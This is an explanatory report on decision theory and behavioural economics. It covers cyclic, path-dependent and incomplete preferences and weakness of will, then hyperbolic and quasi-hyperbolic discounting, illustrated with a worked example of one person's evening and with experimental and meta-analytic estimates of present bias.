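# Cyclic and path-dependent preferences in humans, and what near-term bias shows about human values

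## Preferences, choices and consistency

In economics and decision theory, a person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher at a given time. Standard models of choice assume that these rankings cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, and do not change merely because time passes. People often seem to break these conditions. Someone takes the drink, skips the run or puts off the report while expecting to be worse off for it. Her ranking may have changed with time, or it may be cyclic, depend on what she did just before, or have gaps. She may also have made a mistake. Experiments can partly settle which of these patterns people show. It is harder to determine whether any of them belongs to people's values and not only to their behaviour, and doing so requires precise terms.

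### Rankings and numbers

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce preferences with an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person ticks one of three answers: she prefers x, she prefers y, or she regards them as equally desirable. Her preferences are the answers she would give, which do not include how strongly she prefers one option to another. Economists express all three answers with one relation, "at least as desirable as", written x ≽ y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold.

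Two conditions make the answers a ranking:

- **Completeness:** for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. She has left no question blank.
- **Transitivity:** if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

When a person's preferences are complete and transitive and the options are finite in number, a utility function can represent her ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for options she likes better. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by building the function from the bottom up. They start with the options she likes no better than any other. There is always at least one, which can be found by going through the options one at a time and keeping the worst so far. Completeness means that she can compare each new option with the one kept, and transitivity means that every discarded option is still at least as good as the one kept. They give the bottom options the number 1 and remove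 them, give the bottom of what remains the number 2, and continue until no options are left. She is indifferent between options with the same number and strictly prefers an option with a higher number to one with a lower number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 50, 51 would work as well as 1, 2, 3.

Now suppose Hannah has a free evening and can finish a report, watch films or go to bed early. She prefers films to bed, bed to the report, and the report to films. The recipe fails because each option beats one of the others, so none is at the bottom. No other recipe would work either, because the number for films would have to exceed the number for bed, which exceeds the number for the report, which exceeds the number for films, and no number is greater than itself. Gaps in the ranking also rule out a utility function, since any two numbers can be compared and would therefore imply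 a comparison that she has not made. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives the general theorem that a relation on a finite set has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive.

Hannah's circle may look perverse, but sensible ingredients can produce it. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a person who settles each pair by a majority of three criteria. Let Hannah's criteria be these:

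- For pleasure tonight, she ranks films first, then bed, then the report.
- For her health, she ranks bed first, then the report, then films, which keep her up late.
- For having something to show her colleagues, she ranks the report first, then films (she can at least talk about them), then bed.

Films rank above bed on two criteria, bed ranks above the report on two, and the report ranks above films on two. Each criterion is transitive, so the cycle comes entirely from how she combines them.

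### What she chose, ranked higher and judged best

"She wanted to watch films" is ambiguous. *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman, 2012) identifies four everyday meanings of "prefer": enjoying one thing more than another, judging one thing better than another, favouring someone (as when a hiring rule gives one group a better chance), and choosing (as when a waiter asks whether a customer would prefer the soup or the salad). Describing Hannah's evening requires separate terms for what she chose, what she ranked higher, and what she judged best.

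A choice is an action, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice so that economists could stop talking about mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed him that far. People have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Choices also depend on beliefs. If Hannah watches films while wrongly believing that she left the only copy of the report at the office, we can't infer from her choice whether she prefers watching films to working on the report.

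When a person chooses between spending the evening on films or on a report, her preference is how she ranks them at that moment, given everything influencing her. She can enjoy films more and still rank the report higher. Her judgement of what is best is her opinion about which option she has most reason to take, which may differ from what is best for her. For example, she might judge it best to spend the evening helping a neighbour.

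Not everyone separates preference from judgement. Hausman argues that preferences in economics are mostly total comparative evaluations, which rank options by every consideration the person thinks relevant, and that these determine her choice unless she makes a mistake in carrying it out. If "preference" is used this way, a person can hardly rank films higher while judging the report better. Using separate words for preference and judgement allows for that possibility, but does not show that anyone is ever in that state.

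### Five versions of one evening

In the morning, Hannah plans to finish a report that evening. At eight, she puts on a film, and then another. These details alone fit five different patterns and two more ordinary explanations.

| Explanation | What happens in Hannah's case | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | In the morning she ranks "report tonight" above "films tonight". At eight she ranks them the other way round, having learned nothing new. | Her ranking of the same dated options at both times, with the same information and circumstances |
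| Cyclic preference | At eight she prefers films to bed, bed to the report, and the report to films. | All three comparisons at one time, and the same circle when she answers again |
| Path-dependent preference | At eight she prefers films if she has just been on the sofa, and the report if she has just been at her desk. | Her ranking at the same hour after different histories, with the same work left and the same films on offer |
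| Incomplete preference | She prefers neither and is not indifferent. She planned one and drifted into the other. | An improvement to one option that she values but that does not settle the choice |
| Weakness of will | She judges the report the better thing to do, knows that she is free to do it, and puts on a film anyway. | Her judgement at the moment she acts, and her freedom to act on it |
| New information | At noon she hears that the deadline has moved to Friday. | Whether her ranking goes back if the news turns out to be false |
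| Noise | She picked almost at random, or pressed the wrong button. | Many similar evenings, with departures from her usual ranking in no steady direction |

More than one row can apply to the same evening. If Hannah's ranking flips between morning and night but she still judges the report to be the better choice, she is both time-inconsistent and weak-willed.

#### Time inconsistency

The phrase "the same dated options" matters more than it may seem. A convenient way to look for time inconsistency is to question someone once, about a pair of rewards close at hand and a similar pair further off. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what is missing from this by defining three properties:

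- **Stationarity:** at a single moment of asking, her ranking of two dated payments stays the same if both move later by the same amount.
- **Time invariance:** her ranking depends on how far away the payments are from the moment of asking, whatever the calendar date.
- **Time consistency:** her ranking of two payments with fixed dates stays the same whenever she is asked.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, time invariance and stationarity imply consistency. If the payments and the moment of asking both move later by the same amount, time invariance keeps the ranking the same. If the payments then move back to their original dates, stationarity keeps it the same again. The person therefore ranks the original pair the same way at the later moment.

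A difference between near and far answers given on one day is a failure of stationarity, and time inconsistency follows only if the person is also time invariant. Suppose Hannah's rent is due today. She chooses $100 now over $105 next week, but she prefers $105 in five weeks to $100 in four weeks, when no rent will be due. Four weeks later, she still chooses to wait for the $105, so her choices are time consistent. Detecting time inconsistency requires asking the same person about the same dated options again at a later date.

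Even that may not be enough, because she may have learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, give an example about snacks, and its numbers also work for Hannah. Suppose that on four evenings in five she comes home tired, and films are better by 1 unit. On the fifth she comes home fresh, and the report is better by 5. (Unlike the ranking numbers above, these units measure how much better one option is.) In the morning she cannot tell which kind of evening it will be. Planning to write the report is the better choice, because its expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. She will still drop the plan on 80% of evenings, without being time-inconsistent.

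For a choice between two options, their result rules out a consistent planner with correct expectations only if the person reverses every time. But a person who wakes up every morning wrongly sure that she will be fresh that night also reverses every time.

Hannah binding herself in advance would be better evidence, for example by giving a neighbour the television remote for the night. Strack and Taubinsky treat such a commitment as an unambiguous sign that her preferences are not time-consistent. If she declines to bind herself, we learn little, since she may not foresee what she will do at eight.

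#### Cycles

A cycle in one set of answers is weak evidence of cyclic preferences unless the same cycle appears when the person answers again. Three comparisons with two possible answers each give eight patterns. Two of the eight are cycles, so a person who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Cycles can also be longer and more ordinary than the one built from Hannah's three criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports a case from the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in which someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second of surfing will prevent her from finishing, but enough of them will. Hannah's films can work the same way. At every point she prefers stopping ten minutes later to stopping now, but she prefers watching nothing to losing the whole evening.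 She could have stated all these preferences at breakfast and would state them again at midnight, even though from outside this looks just like a change of mind at eight o'clock.

#### History and gaps

Path dependence is hard to isolate because changing a person's history can also change their options. If Hannah has spent an hour at her desk, she has less of the report left to write, and she may have discovered that it is easier than she feared. Similarly, finishing a half-watched film is a different option from starting one. A different ranking counts as path-dependent only if the remaining work, the films and the facts she knows are the same.

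A gap in a person's preferences can produce similar behaviour, because someone who ranks neither option higher may carry on with whatever she has begun. Choices alone are a poor guide to whether such a gap exists, since a person who is forced to choose will always pick something. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Kay, for whom neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course is better than the other. A seven-day holiday is better for her than a six-day one, but it is still not better than the course. If Kay had been indifferent between the original options, the extra day would have made her prefer the holiday.

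However, Kay might have complete preferences but notice a difference only when it exceeds some threshold. She could then value the holiday slightly less than the course and the longer holiday slightly more, without noticing either difference, even though she can tell the two holidays apart. If the threshold is fixed, two successive improvements that she notices must add up to more than twice the threshold, so the first and last holidays cannot both be within the threshold of the course. A gap that remains after several noticeable improvements is therefore much better evidence of incomplete preferences than a gap that remains after one. It may still close on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between gaps that can close in exactly one way, in several ways, and not at all.

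Gaps in a person's preferences can do harm even when no preference reverses. Suppose Hannah turns down an evening at the cinema with friends to write a report, and then watches films alone instead. She does not rank either kind of film evening against writing the report, so each choice is defensible on its own. But she ends up watching films alone when she definitely prefers going to the cinema with friends. The philosopher John Broome makes the same point with Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain, having already damaged his son's trust.

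#### Weakness of will

The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* gives the traditional definition of weakness of will, in which a person judges it better to do A than B, believes that she is free to do A, and tries to do B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens. He held that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open will continue on the present one. If he is right, Hannah's judgement must have changed by the time she reached for the remote. Her regret the next morning doesn't tell us whether it did, because it shows only what she thought by then.

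*Weakness of will as intention-violation* summarises the philosopher Richard Holton's view that the central cases of weakness of will are failures to act on one's intentions, and that revising an intention counts as weakness only when one should not have revised it. Holton could therefore call Hannah weak-willed even if, at eight, she sincerely thought films the better idea. This report uses "weakness of will" in its traditional sense, because Holton's sense would overlap with time inconsistency by definition. Sarah Stroud has argued that some procrastination may fit neither account. The evening lost ten minutes at a time looks like a possible example, since Hannah may never have judged that these particular ten minutes were a mistake, or resolved to stop at any particular point.

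### From behaviour to values

Hannah's evening reveals different things about her values depending on which explanation is right. If she pressed the wrong button, it reveals nothing. If she was weak-willed, she still judged the report to be better, and her choice of the films is poor evidence against that judgement. If she is time-inconsistent, she has two rankings, and anyone who gives the morning's more weight than the evening's has to explain why. If her preferences are cyclic, there is no underlying utility function for an observer to find.

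One way to separate values from mere behaviour is to ask which preferences would survive reflection. Philosophers who define welfare by preferences often use this idea. Richard Arneson, for example, counts the preferences a person would have if she had deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors in reasoning. Many of Hannah's reversals might then disappear. Her circular preferences might not, since she could calmly consider pleasure, health and her colleagues' good opinion and still want to choose whichever of two options is better on most of them. There seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideal preferences from her actual ones, so any claim that a pattern belongs to her values has to rest on indirect evidence: whether it recurs, whether she endorses it when she sees it, and what she will give up to keep it or be rid of it.

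## Near-term bias and hyperbolic discounting

Hannah may have put on a film because her ranking of the evening's options changed as eight o'clock approached. Economists and psychologists usually model such changes with a discount function, which gives the weight a person puts on a reward depending on how long she must wait for it. If the weight falls as the wait grows, she has a near-term bias, meaning that she cares more about a good or bad event because it is nearer in the future. Whether this bias makes her change her mind depends on the shape of the function.

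### Three discount functions

Suppose that an evening of films gives Hannah 8 units of pleasure that same evening, and that working on the report gives her a benefit of 10 units the next day, when her colleagues read it. Researchers mostly use one of three functions to compare the two:

- **Exponential:** a reward of A units that comes in t days has a present value of A × δᵗ, where δ is at most 1. Every day of waiting takes off the same proportion.
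- **Hyperbolic:** a reward of A units after a delay of D days has a present value of A ÷ (1 + kD), where a larger k means steeper discounting. The first day of waiting takes off a larger proportion than the tenth.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic:** an immediate reward keeps its full value of A, and a reward that comes in t days has a present value of β × δᵗ × A. A person with β below 1 is present-biased, because she marks down everything that isn't immediate.

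The quasi-hyperbolic function is the easiest to work with. Let δ = 1, so that discounting depends only on whether a reward comes now or later. If β = 0.75, then on the night Hannah compares 8 for the films with 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 for the report, and she watches films. A day earlier, neither reward was immediate, so she discounted both, compared 6 with 7.5, and preferred the report. With a much milder bias of β = 0.938, the report is worth 9.38 to her on the night, and she sticks to her plan.

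More generally, call the smaller, sooner reward S and the larger, later one L. When S is available immediately, she takes it if S > βL. Beforehand, she prefers L if βS < βL, that is, if S < L. She therefore reverses exactly when S is between βL and L. With β = 0.75, any pleasure worth between 7.5 and 10 will pull her away from the report. With β = 0.938, the pleasure has to be worth between 9.38 and 10, so a mildly biased person reverses only when the two rewards are nearly equal, and she loses less than 0.62 units when she does.

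The same condition covers unpleasant tasks. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, repeat an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, someone chooses between spending seven painful hours on tax forms on April 1 and spending eight on April 15. With β = 0.75, she compares 5.25 with 6 in February and picks April 1. When April 1 arrives, she compares 7 with 6 and puts the forms off until April 15.

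An exponential discounter never reverses her preference like this. Suppose S comes in n days and L comes d days after that. She compares δⁿ × S with δⁿ⁺ᵈ × L. Dividing both by δⁿ leaves S and δᵈ × L. Neither depends on n, so she ranks the two rewards the same way however far off they are. She can still be very impatient. If δ = 0.75, she takes the 8 over the 10 on the night, as she had planned all week.

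In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether someone who is free to reconsider a plan will still follow it if everything turns out as expected. If the weight she gives a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, she will in general follow the plan only if that weight falls at a constant rate. Someone dividing her spending between 1957 and 1958 then gives the two years the same relative importance in 1956 as she does in 1957. Strotz distinguished distance from calendar date. A person may put extra weight on champagne on September 26 because it is her birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the day approaches.

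With the hyperbolic function, Hannah's ranking changes when S ÷ (1 + kD) equals L ÷ (1 + k(D + d)), which happens at D = Sd ÷ (L − S) − 1/k. For rewards of 8 and 10 that come a day apart, she switches to the films 4 − 1/k days before them. If k = 1, she switches three days ahead. If k is below 0.25, D is negative, so she never switches. She prefers the report whenever the films are four or more days away, however large k is.

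The three functions can give the same values when Hannah chooses tonight but different values when she plans earlier. In each column below, Hannah values 10 units tomorrow at 7.5 units now. Each cell gives the present value of the films, then that of the report.

| When the films are | Exponential (δ = 0.75) | Hyperbolic (k = 1/3) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.75, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 8 against 7.5 | 8 against 7.5 | 8 against 7.5 |
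| Tomorrow night | 6 against 5.6 | 6 against 6 | 6 against 7.5 |
| In two nights | 4.5 against 4.2 | 4.8 against 5 | 6 against 7.5 |

The psychiatrist George Ainslie did much to establish the hyperbolic curve as a description of how animals and people behave. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic function in 1968 to study saving by successive generations that each favour themselves. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single consumer who disagrees with her own later choices, and most economists now use this version. Ainslie complains in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that they chose it because it keeps the mathematics manageable, not because it fits experience. Under the quasi-hyperbolic function, Hannah can change her mind only when the films become immediate, but under the hyperbolic one she might give up on the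 report days ahead.

### Foreseeing the reversal

People also differ in whether they foresee that their preferences will change. Strotz thought that someone who does not recognise her inconsistency will typically be a spendthrift, always planning to save later. Someone who does recognise it can either bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared these two types systematically in 1999. A naive person believes that her future β will be 1, while a sophisticated person knows its true value. A partially naive person expects to be biased, but less than she will be.

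The day before, a sophisticated Hannah with β = 0.75 values writing the report at 7.5 and watching films at 6. She knows she will watch the films unless she binds herself, so she would give up as much as 1.5 units of immediate pleasure to commit to the report. A naive Hannah would give up nothing, because she expects to write the report anyway. Laibson's consumer binds herself with an asset that she must start selling one period before she receives the money, so she can't sell it to fund spending today.

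Foresight can help with unpleasant tasks even when no such device is available. Suppose a tax form will take 7 hours today, 8 tomorrow, 9 the day after and 10 on the final day, and β = 0.75 as before. A naive person compares 7 hours now with 0.75 × 8 = 6 and puts the form off, sure that she will do it tomorrow. She reasons the same way on each of the next two days and ends up spending 10 hours. A sophisticated person works backwards. She sees that she would delay on the third day, and therefore on the second, so putting the form off today means spending 10 hours on the last day. Since 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 is more than 7, she does it today.

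With pleasures, foresight can leave a person worse off. Suppose Hannah can have 8 units today, 10 tomorrow or 13 the day after, and she values any future pleasure at 0.75 of a present one. If she is naive, she waits today because 0.75 × 13 = 9.75 is more than 8, then gives in tomorrow because 10 is more than 9.75. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will give in tomorrow, so she compares 8 with 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and takes the 8 today, which is 2 units less than she would get if she were naive.

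### What a single questionnaire can detect

These calculations all use the same β or k on every day, an assumption Halevy calls time invariance. If that assumption fails, a person can violate stationarity on a one-day questionnaire and still be time-consistent, as in the case of Hannah's rent.

To measure how often stationarity and time consistency differ, Halevy questioned first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia twice, four weeks apart. In the first session, the students chose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five weeks. In the second, they faced the immediate choice again. They also answered the same questions for $10, and most of them were paid according to those answers. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 61 were time-inconsistent on the $100 questions. A one-day questionnaire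 would have missed 25 of the 61, because they treated near and far payments alike on the first day. Another 15 students treated near and far payments differently on the first day but made the same choice about weeks four and five when the time came, so a one-day questionnaire would have wrongly counted them as inconsistent.

Only 3 of the 117 students answered exactly as a quasi-hyperbolic discounter would, with equal impatience about immediate money on both dates and more patience about money four weeks away. A one-dollar difference in an answer can move a student to another category, but allowing for that still leaves only 3. However, these were choices about money, and some students may have needed cash. Of the 64 whose answers about an immediate $100 changed between the two dates, 21 took every immediate payment on one of those dates. So the result is stronger evidence against inferring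 inconsistency from one-day questionnaires about money than against present bias for pleasures like Hannah's films.

### Doubt and changing tastes

A preference for sooner rewards may not be a near-term bias, even when it is well measured. Latham, Miller and Norton (2023), in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, give the example of Annie, a labradoodle who would rather have her liver cake now than this evening. She may expect the cake to go stale, someone else to eat it, or her appetite to fade. If she would not care about the timing without these worries, her near-bias is only apparent. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, likewise distinguishes pure time bias, which is a preference about when an event happens as such, from a preference about the order of events, such as wanting one's life to get better as it goes on.

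Doubt about whether a reward will arrive is the hardest of these to separate from bias, because it can produce the same curves. If a promised reward has a constant chance of falling through each day (a constant hazard rate), its expected value declines exponentially with delay. In 1998, Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that a person should then average the exponential curves, weighting each possible hazard rate λ by its probability f(λ). If f(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), so that low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, the average of e^(−λt) for a delay t is exactly 1 ÷ (1 + kt). This is the hyperbolic function, so a person who discounts hyperbolically may have no near-term bias. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*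 points out that Sozou's explanation gives no role to a dislike of waiting.

To see why the curve flattens, suppose a friend offers Hannah rewards of 8 and 10 units a day apart. She thinks it equally likely that the friend is completely reliable or that he has a 50% chance of withdrawing the whole offer each night. The offer then has a 0.75 chance of surviving one night and a 0.625 chance of surviving two.

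- For 8 today against 10 tomorrow, she compares 8 with 7.5 and takes the 8.
- For 8 tomorrow against 10 the day after, she compares 6 with 6.25 and prefers the 10.

She would look like a hyperbolic discounter on a one-day questionnaire. But suppose she chooses the second pair and the offer is still open the next morning. She now has evidence that her friend is reliable, so the chance of the offer surviving another night rises to five in six. The 10 is now worth 8.33 to her, and she still prefers to wait, by a slightly wider margin than before. Dasgupta and Maskin raise this objection to Sozou's account as an explanation of real reversals. On that account, someone who planned in February to do her taxes on April 1 should be even more resolved to do them when the day comes.

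Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird choosing between raspberries that should ripen soon and better blackberries that should ripen later, when either might ripen early. At first the blackberries are the better bet, partly because the bird might not have to wait the full time. As days pass and nothing ripens, an early blackberry crop becomes less likely. So does an early raspberry crop, but the raspberries are due soon anyway, so at some point the bird does better by switching. The bird changes its plan because it has learned something, so it isn't being time-inconsistent. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to situations like this one, and that these urges lead to mistakes when the dates are fixed. If they are right, Hannah's impatience at eight o'clock could have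 a sensible origin and still be a mistake about her films.

### Is near-term bias irrational?

Suppose that Hannah is certain of both rewards, will enjoy each as much as she expects, and still takes the 8. According to Latham and colleagues, most researchers agree that hyperbolic discounting is irrational, but for different reasons. Economists have typically objected only to the inconsistency, and would not object if Hannah discounted exponentially and chose the 8 however far away the two rewards were. Philosophers have typically objected to that as well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for example, held that a mere difference in time gives no reason to care more about one moment's experience than another's.

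The complaint about inconsistency usually takes the form of a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off than when she started. Suppose Hannah, with β = 0.75, is due to receive the 8. The day before, she pays a small fee to swap it for the 10. The next day, she pays another fee to swap back. She ends up with the 8 but has paid two fees, an outcome she ranks on both days below simply keeping the 8.

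Podgorski collects several objections to this argument. Hannah would escape the pump if she became more patient overnight, so the argument has to assume time invariance, and it is hard to see why rationality should require that. The argument also seems to apply too widely, since someone who cares most about her career at 25 and about her family at 40 could lose money in the same way, and few people would call her irrational. Hannah also never controls both trades at once. If she did, she would make the first and refuse the second. One could add that a sophisticated Hannah would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

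As a repair, Podgorski suggests that having an attitude to delay commits a person to endorsing the same attitude tomorrow. Hannah would then be endorsing a self-defeating pattern at a single moment, while the 25-year-old would not have to endorse her later priorities. Podgorski admits that it is unclear what "endorse" could mean here. It can't mean wanting to have the attitude, because the day before her choice Hannah would want to wake up with β = 1.

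Sidgwick's objection to near-term bias does not depend on a series of trades. In Podgorski's version, a rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. Whether a pleasure comes sooner or later is such a difference, so near-term bias is irrational. A preference for chocolate over vanilla is not arbitrary, because the person who has it enjoys chocolate more. Hannah cannot defend her preference this way, because she has already counted everything she will enjoy.

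One reply, following David Hume, is that basic preferences can't be rational or irrational. A milder reply is that a preference is permissible when there are no reasons for or against it, just as an action is when there are no moral reasons either way. A third is that Hannah's wanting the pleasure sooner is itself a reason for her to have it sooner. Podgorski's example of Garfield shows a problem for all three. Garfield so dislikes having pain on Mondays that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic on Monday. If Hannah's preference is permissible on any of these grounds, Garfield's seems to be too. A reader who is sure that Garfield is irrational should probably reject all three replies, and would then need another way to defend Hannah.

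Appealing to Hannah's self-interest adds little, even though she gets 8 when she could have had 10. A rule that people must always prefer what is best for themselves would also prohibit generosity, and a weaker rule that they must give their own good some weight would allow Hannah to care about timing as well.

The argument from arbitrariness also counts against future bias, the preference for pain to be in the past rather than the future, which most people find reasonable. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, discusses Derek Parfit's case of a patient who wakes up unsure whether she had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would hope to have had the longer operation yesterday. If an experience's position relative to the present can never matter, this hope is irrational too. Some philosophers, including Dougherty, accept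 that conclusion, but anyone who does not must explain why it can matter whether an experience is past or future if it can't matter whether it comes sooner or later.

Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew defend something like near-term bias, but in a way that does not excuse Garfield. On their view, a person's concern for her future selves properly depends on how closely her memories, intentions and values connect her to them. These connections tend to weaken with time, so she may reasonably care less about her distant future. McMahan's best-known case is a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years but would wipe out her memories and radically change her personality. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational, and explains this by her weak connection to the person who would wake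 up.

Podgorski would take the treatment, and thinks the doubters may be moved by something else, such as wanting to finish projects they care about now. That gives them a reason to favour present goals, but it doesn't make a later self's pleasure or pain count for less. To isolate pain, Podgorski imagines that Jekyll needs an operation next week, as well as a pill that will suppress his memory and personality for a day. The operation will cause one hour of agony if he has it before taking the pill, or two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. If weak connection to a later self made five years outweigh sixty, it should easily make two hours of disconnected pain matter less than one ordinary hour. Yet it seems clear that Jekyll should choose the single hour. The case is persuasive about pain and pleasure, which are also the kind of goods at stake in Hannah's films, but one could still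 discount the projects of a later self who no longer shares one's values.

Connection also doesn't change over time in a way that would justify Hannah's discounting. It can recover after a temporary change, as Jekyll's does when the pill wears off, so it doesn't always decrease with delay. When it does fade, it usually fades over years. Hannah tonight shares almost all her memories, plans and values with Hannah tomorrow, but with β = 0.75 and δ = 1, she discounts tomorrow's benefit by a quarter and a benefit ten years away by the same fraction.

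## How strong present bias is when measured

The two values of β in Hannah's calculations, 0.938 and 0.75, are averages from experiments. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies that estimated the quasi-hyperbolic model. For money, they put β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers to report some results more readily than others. For other rewards, they put it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no evidence of selective reporting. On average, people marked down money by about 6% merely because it was not immediate, and other rewards by about a quarter.

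### Money and other rewards

The usual explanation for the gap is that people do not consume money when they receive it. Suppose Hannah has $500 in the bank and can have another $100 today or $105 next week. She will eat the same dinner tonight whichever she picks, so she may well take the $105 even if she is strongly present-biased about dinners. Her choice would reveal her impatience for dinner only if she could not pay for one without the $100. With a snack or a chore, the experimenter controls when the pleasure or the tedium happens. Cheung and colleagues found that present bias was stronger for work than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

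Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, had earlier analysed 81 estimates from 62 papers. For money, β was significantly below 1 in 57% of estimates, not significantly different from 1 in 36%, and above 1, showing future bias, in 7%. The median was 0.96, but the mean was 0.86 because a minority of studies found very strong present bias. Only 13 of the 81 estimates concerned anything other than money, and 10 of those showed present bias. The bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students, so experiments on students may understate it. It did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical choices.

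*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers a single method, in which people divide a budget between two dates at several interest rates. Its 220 estimates, from 28 articles, show present bias on average, with modest selective reporting. The type of reward explained the most variation in the estimates, though it explained less after correction for selective reporting. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) reports that the final version of the meta-analysis gives no evidence of present bias for money and a corrected β between 0.90 and 0.99 for work.

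These figures are closer to 1 than those of Cheung and colleagues, probably in part because the non-monetary studies that Imai and colleagues analysed mostly used tedious work, while Cheung and colleagues also included food and health. The measurement method may matter less. In their 2021 analysis, Cheung and colleagues found that convex budgets gave values of β closer to 1 than lists of either-or choices did, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for other features of the studies.

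Estimates also depend on how soon the "immediate" reward arrives. Imai and colleagues found that the delay before the "immediate" payment affected β in the money studies. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which the economist Ned Augenblick found that a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. If so, people may already treat a payment at the end of the day as a future one, and an experiment that uses such a payment will miss much of the bias.

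### Asking the same people twice

A β below 1 does not by itself show that anyone changed her mind. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out that most researchers who test for time inconsistency question people only once. Keren and Roelofsma (1995), for example, found that 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, while only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. A person can choose the $50 in the first case and the $55 in the second without ever reversing a plan, as the example of Hannah's rent showed.

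New information can also explain a reversal. In a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful. Researchers have often cited this as evidence of hyperbolic discounting, but Read and colleagues note that almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans.

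Two small experiments that asked people twice to choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later gave opposite results. In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25% more the following Monday. The patients chose several days ahead and could choose again on Friday, and those who changed their minds mostly switched to the Friday money. In 2009, Sayman and Öncüler used almost the same design with 38 business students, and those who changed their minds mostly switched to waiting. Read and colleagues suspect that group pressure explains both results, since the members of each group saw one another daily. Patients may have encouraged one another to have cash for the weekend, and students to take the better return. The patients may also have given their advance choices little thought, because those choices were not binding.

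To avoid these problems, Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email with people who chose alone and had no reason to think their first choice was provisional. Participants chose between a smaller, sooner amount and a larger, later one, first several weeks before the sooner payment and then immediately before it. Most payments were Amazon gift certificates. Participants were equally likely to switch in either direction, whereas hyperbolic discounting predicts that people who change their minds will mostly become less patient as the sooner payment approaches. This is good evidence against a strong present bias for money, but weaker evidence about Hannah's films, because a gift certificate is not itself a pleasure and its owner can spend it whenever she likes.

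Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working over Time*, instead asked participants to divide a fixed amount of tedious work between two dates. Participants decided once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. Either decision could be the one that counted, so they had a reason to take both seriously. They planned to do about 50% of the work on the earlier date, but chose to do only about 45% when it came, according to approximate figures from Strack and Taubinsky.

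To estimate β from that shift, we have to assume how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up. Suppose the unpleasantness of doing a share x of the work is x². People then divide the work so that one more task would be equally unpleasant on either date, after discounting. When they choose in advance, both dates are in the future, so they split the work equally. When they choose on the first date, the share x they do that day satisfies 2x = β × 2(1 − x), so β = x ÷ (1 − x) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82. If the unpleasantness is x³ instead, the same shift gives β = 0.82² = 0.67. Researchers can estimate how quickly unpleasantness grows by varying the exchange rate, so that putting off one task means doing more or less than one later.

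Augenblick and colleagues ran a companion experiment with money and found very little time inconsistency. The 2015 version of *Working over Time* also reports that people who showed more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment. That link would be surprising if participants' changes of plan were only noise.

### Certain and immediate

Participants in such experiments usually make many decisions, and the experimenter carries out one of them at random. This stops people from treating their decisions as one combined choice. It also means that no single choice is certain to have consequences, whereas if Hannah puts on a film at eight o'clock, she will watch it.

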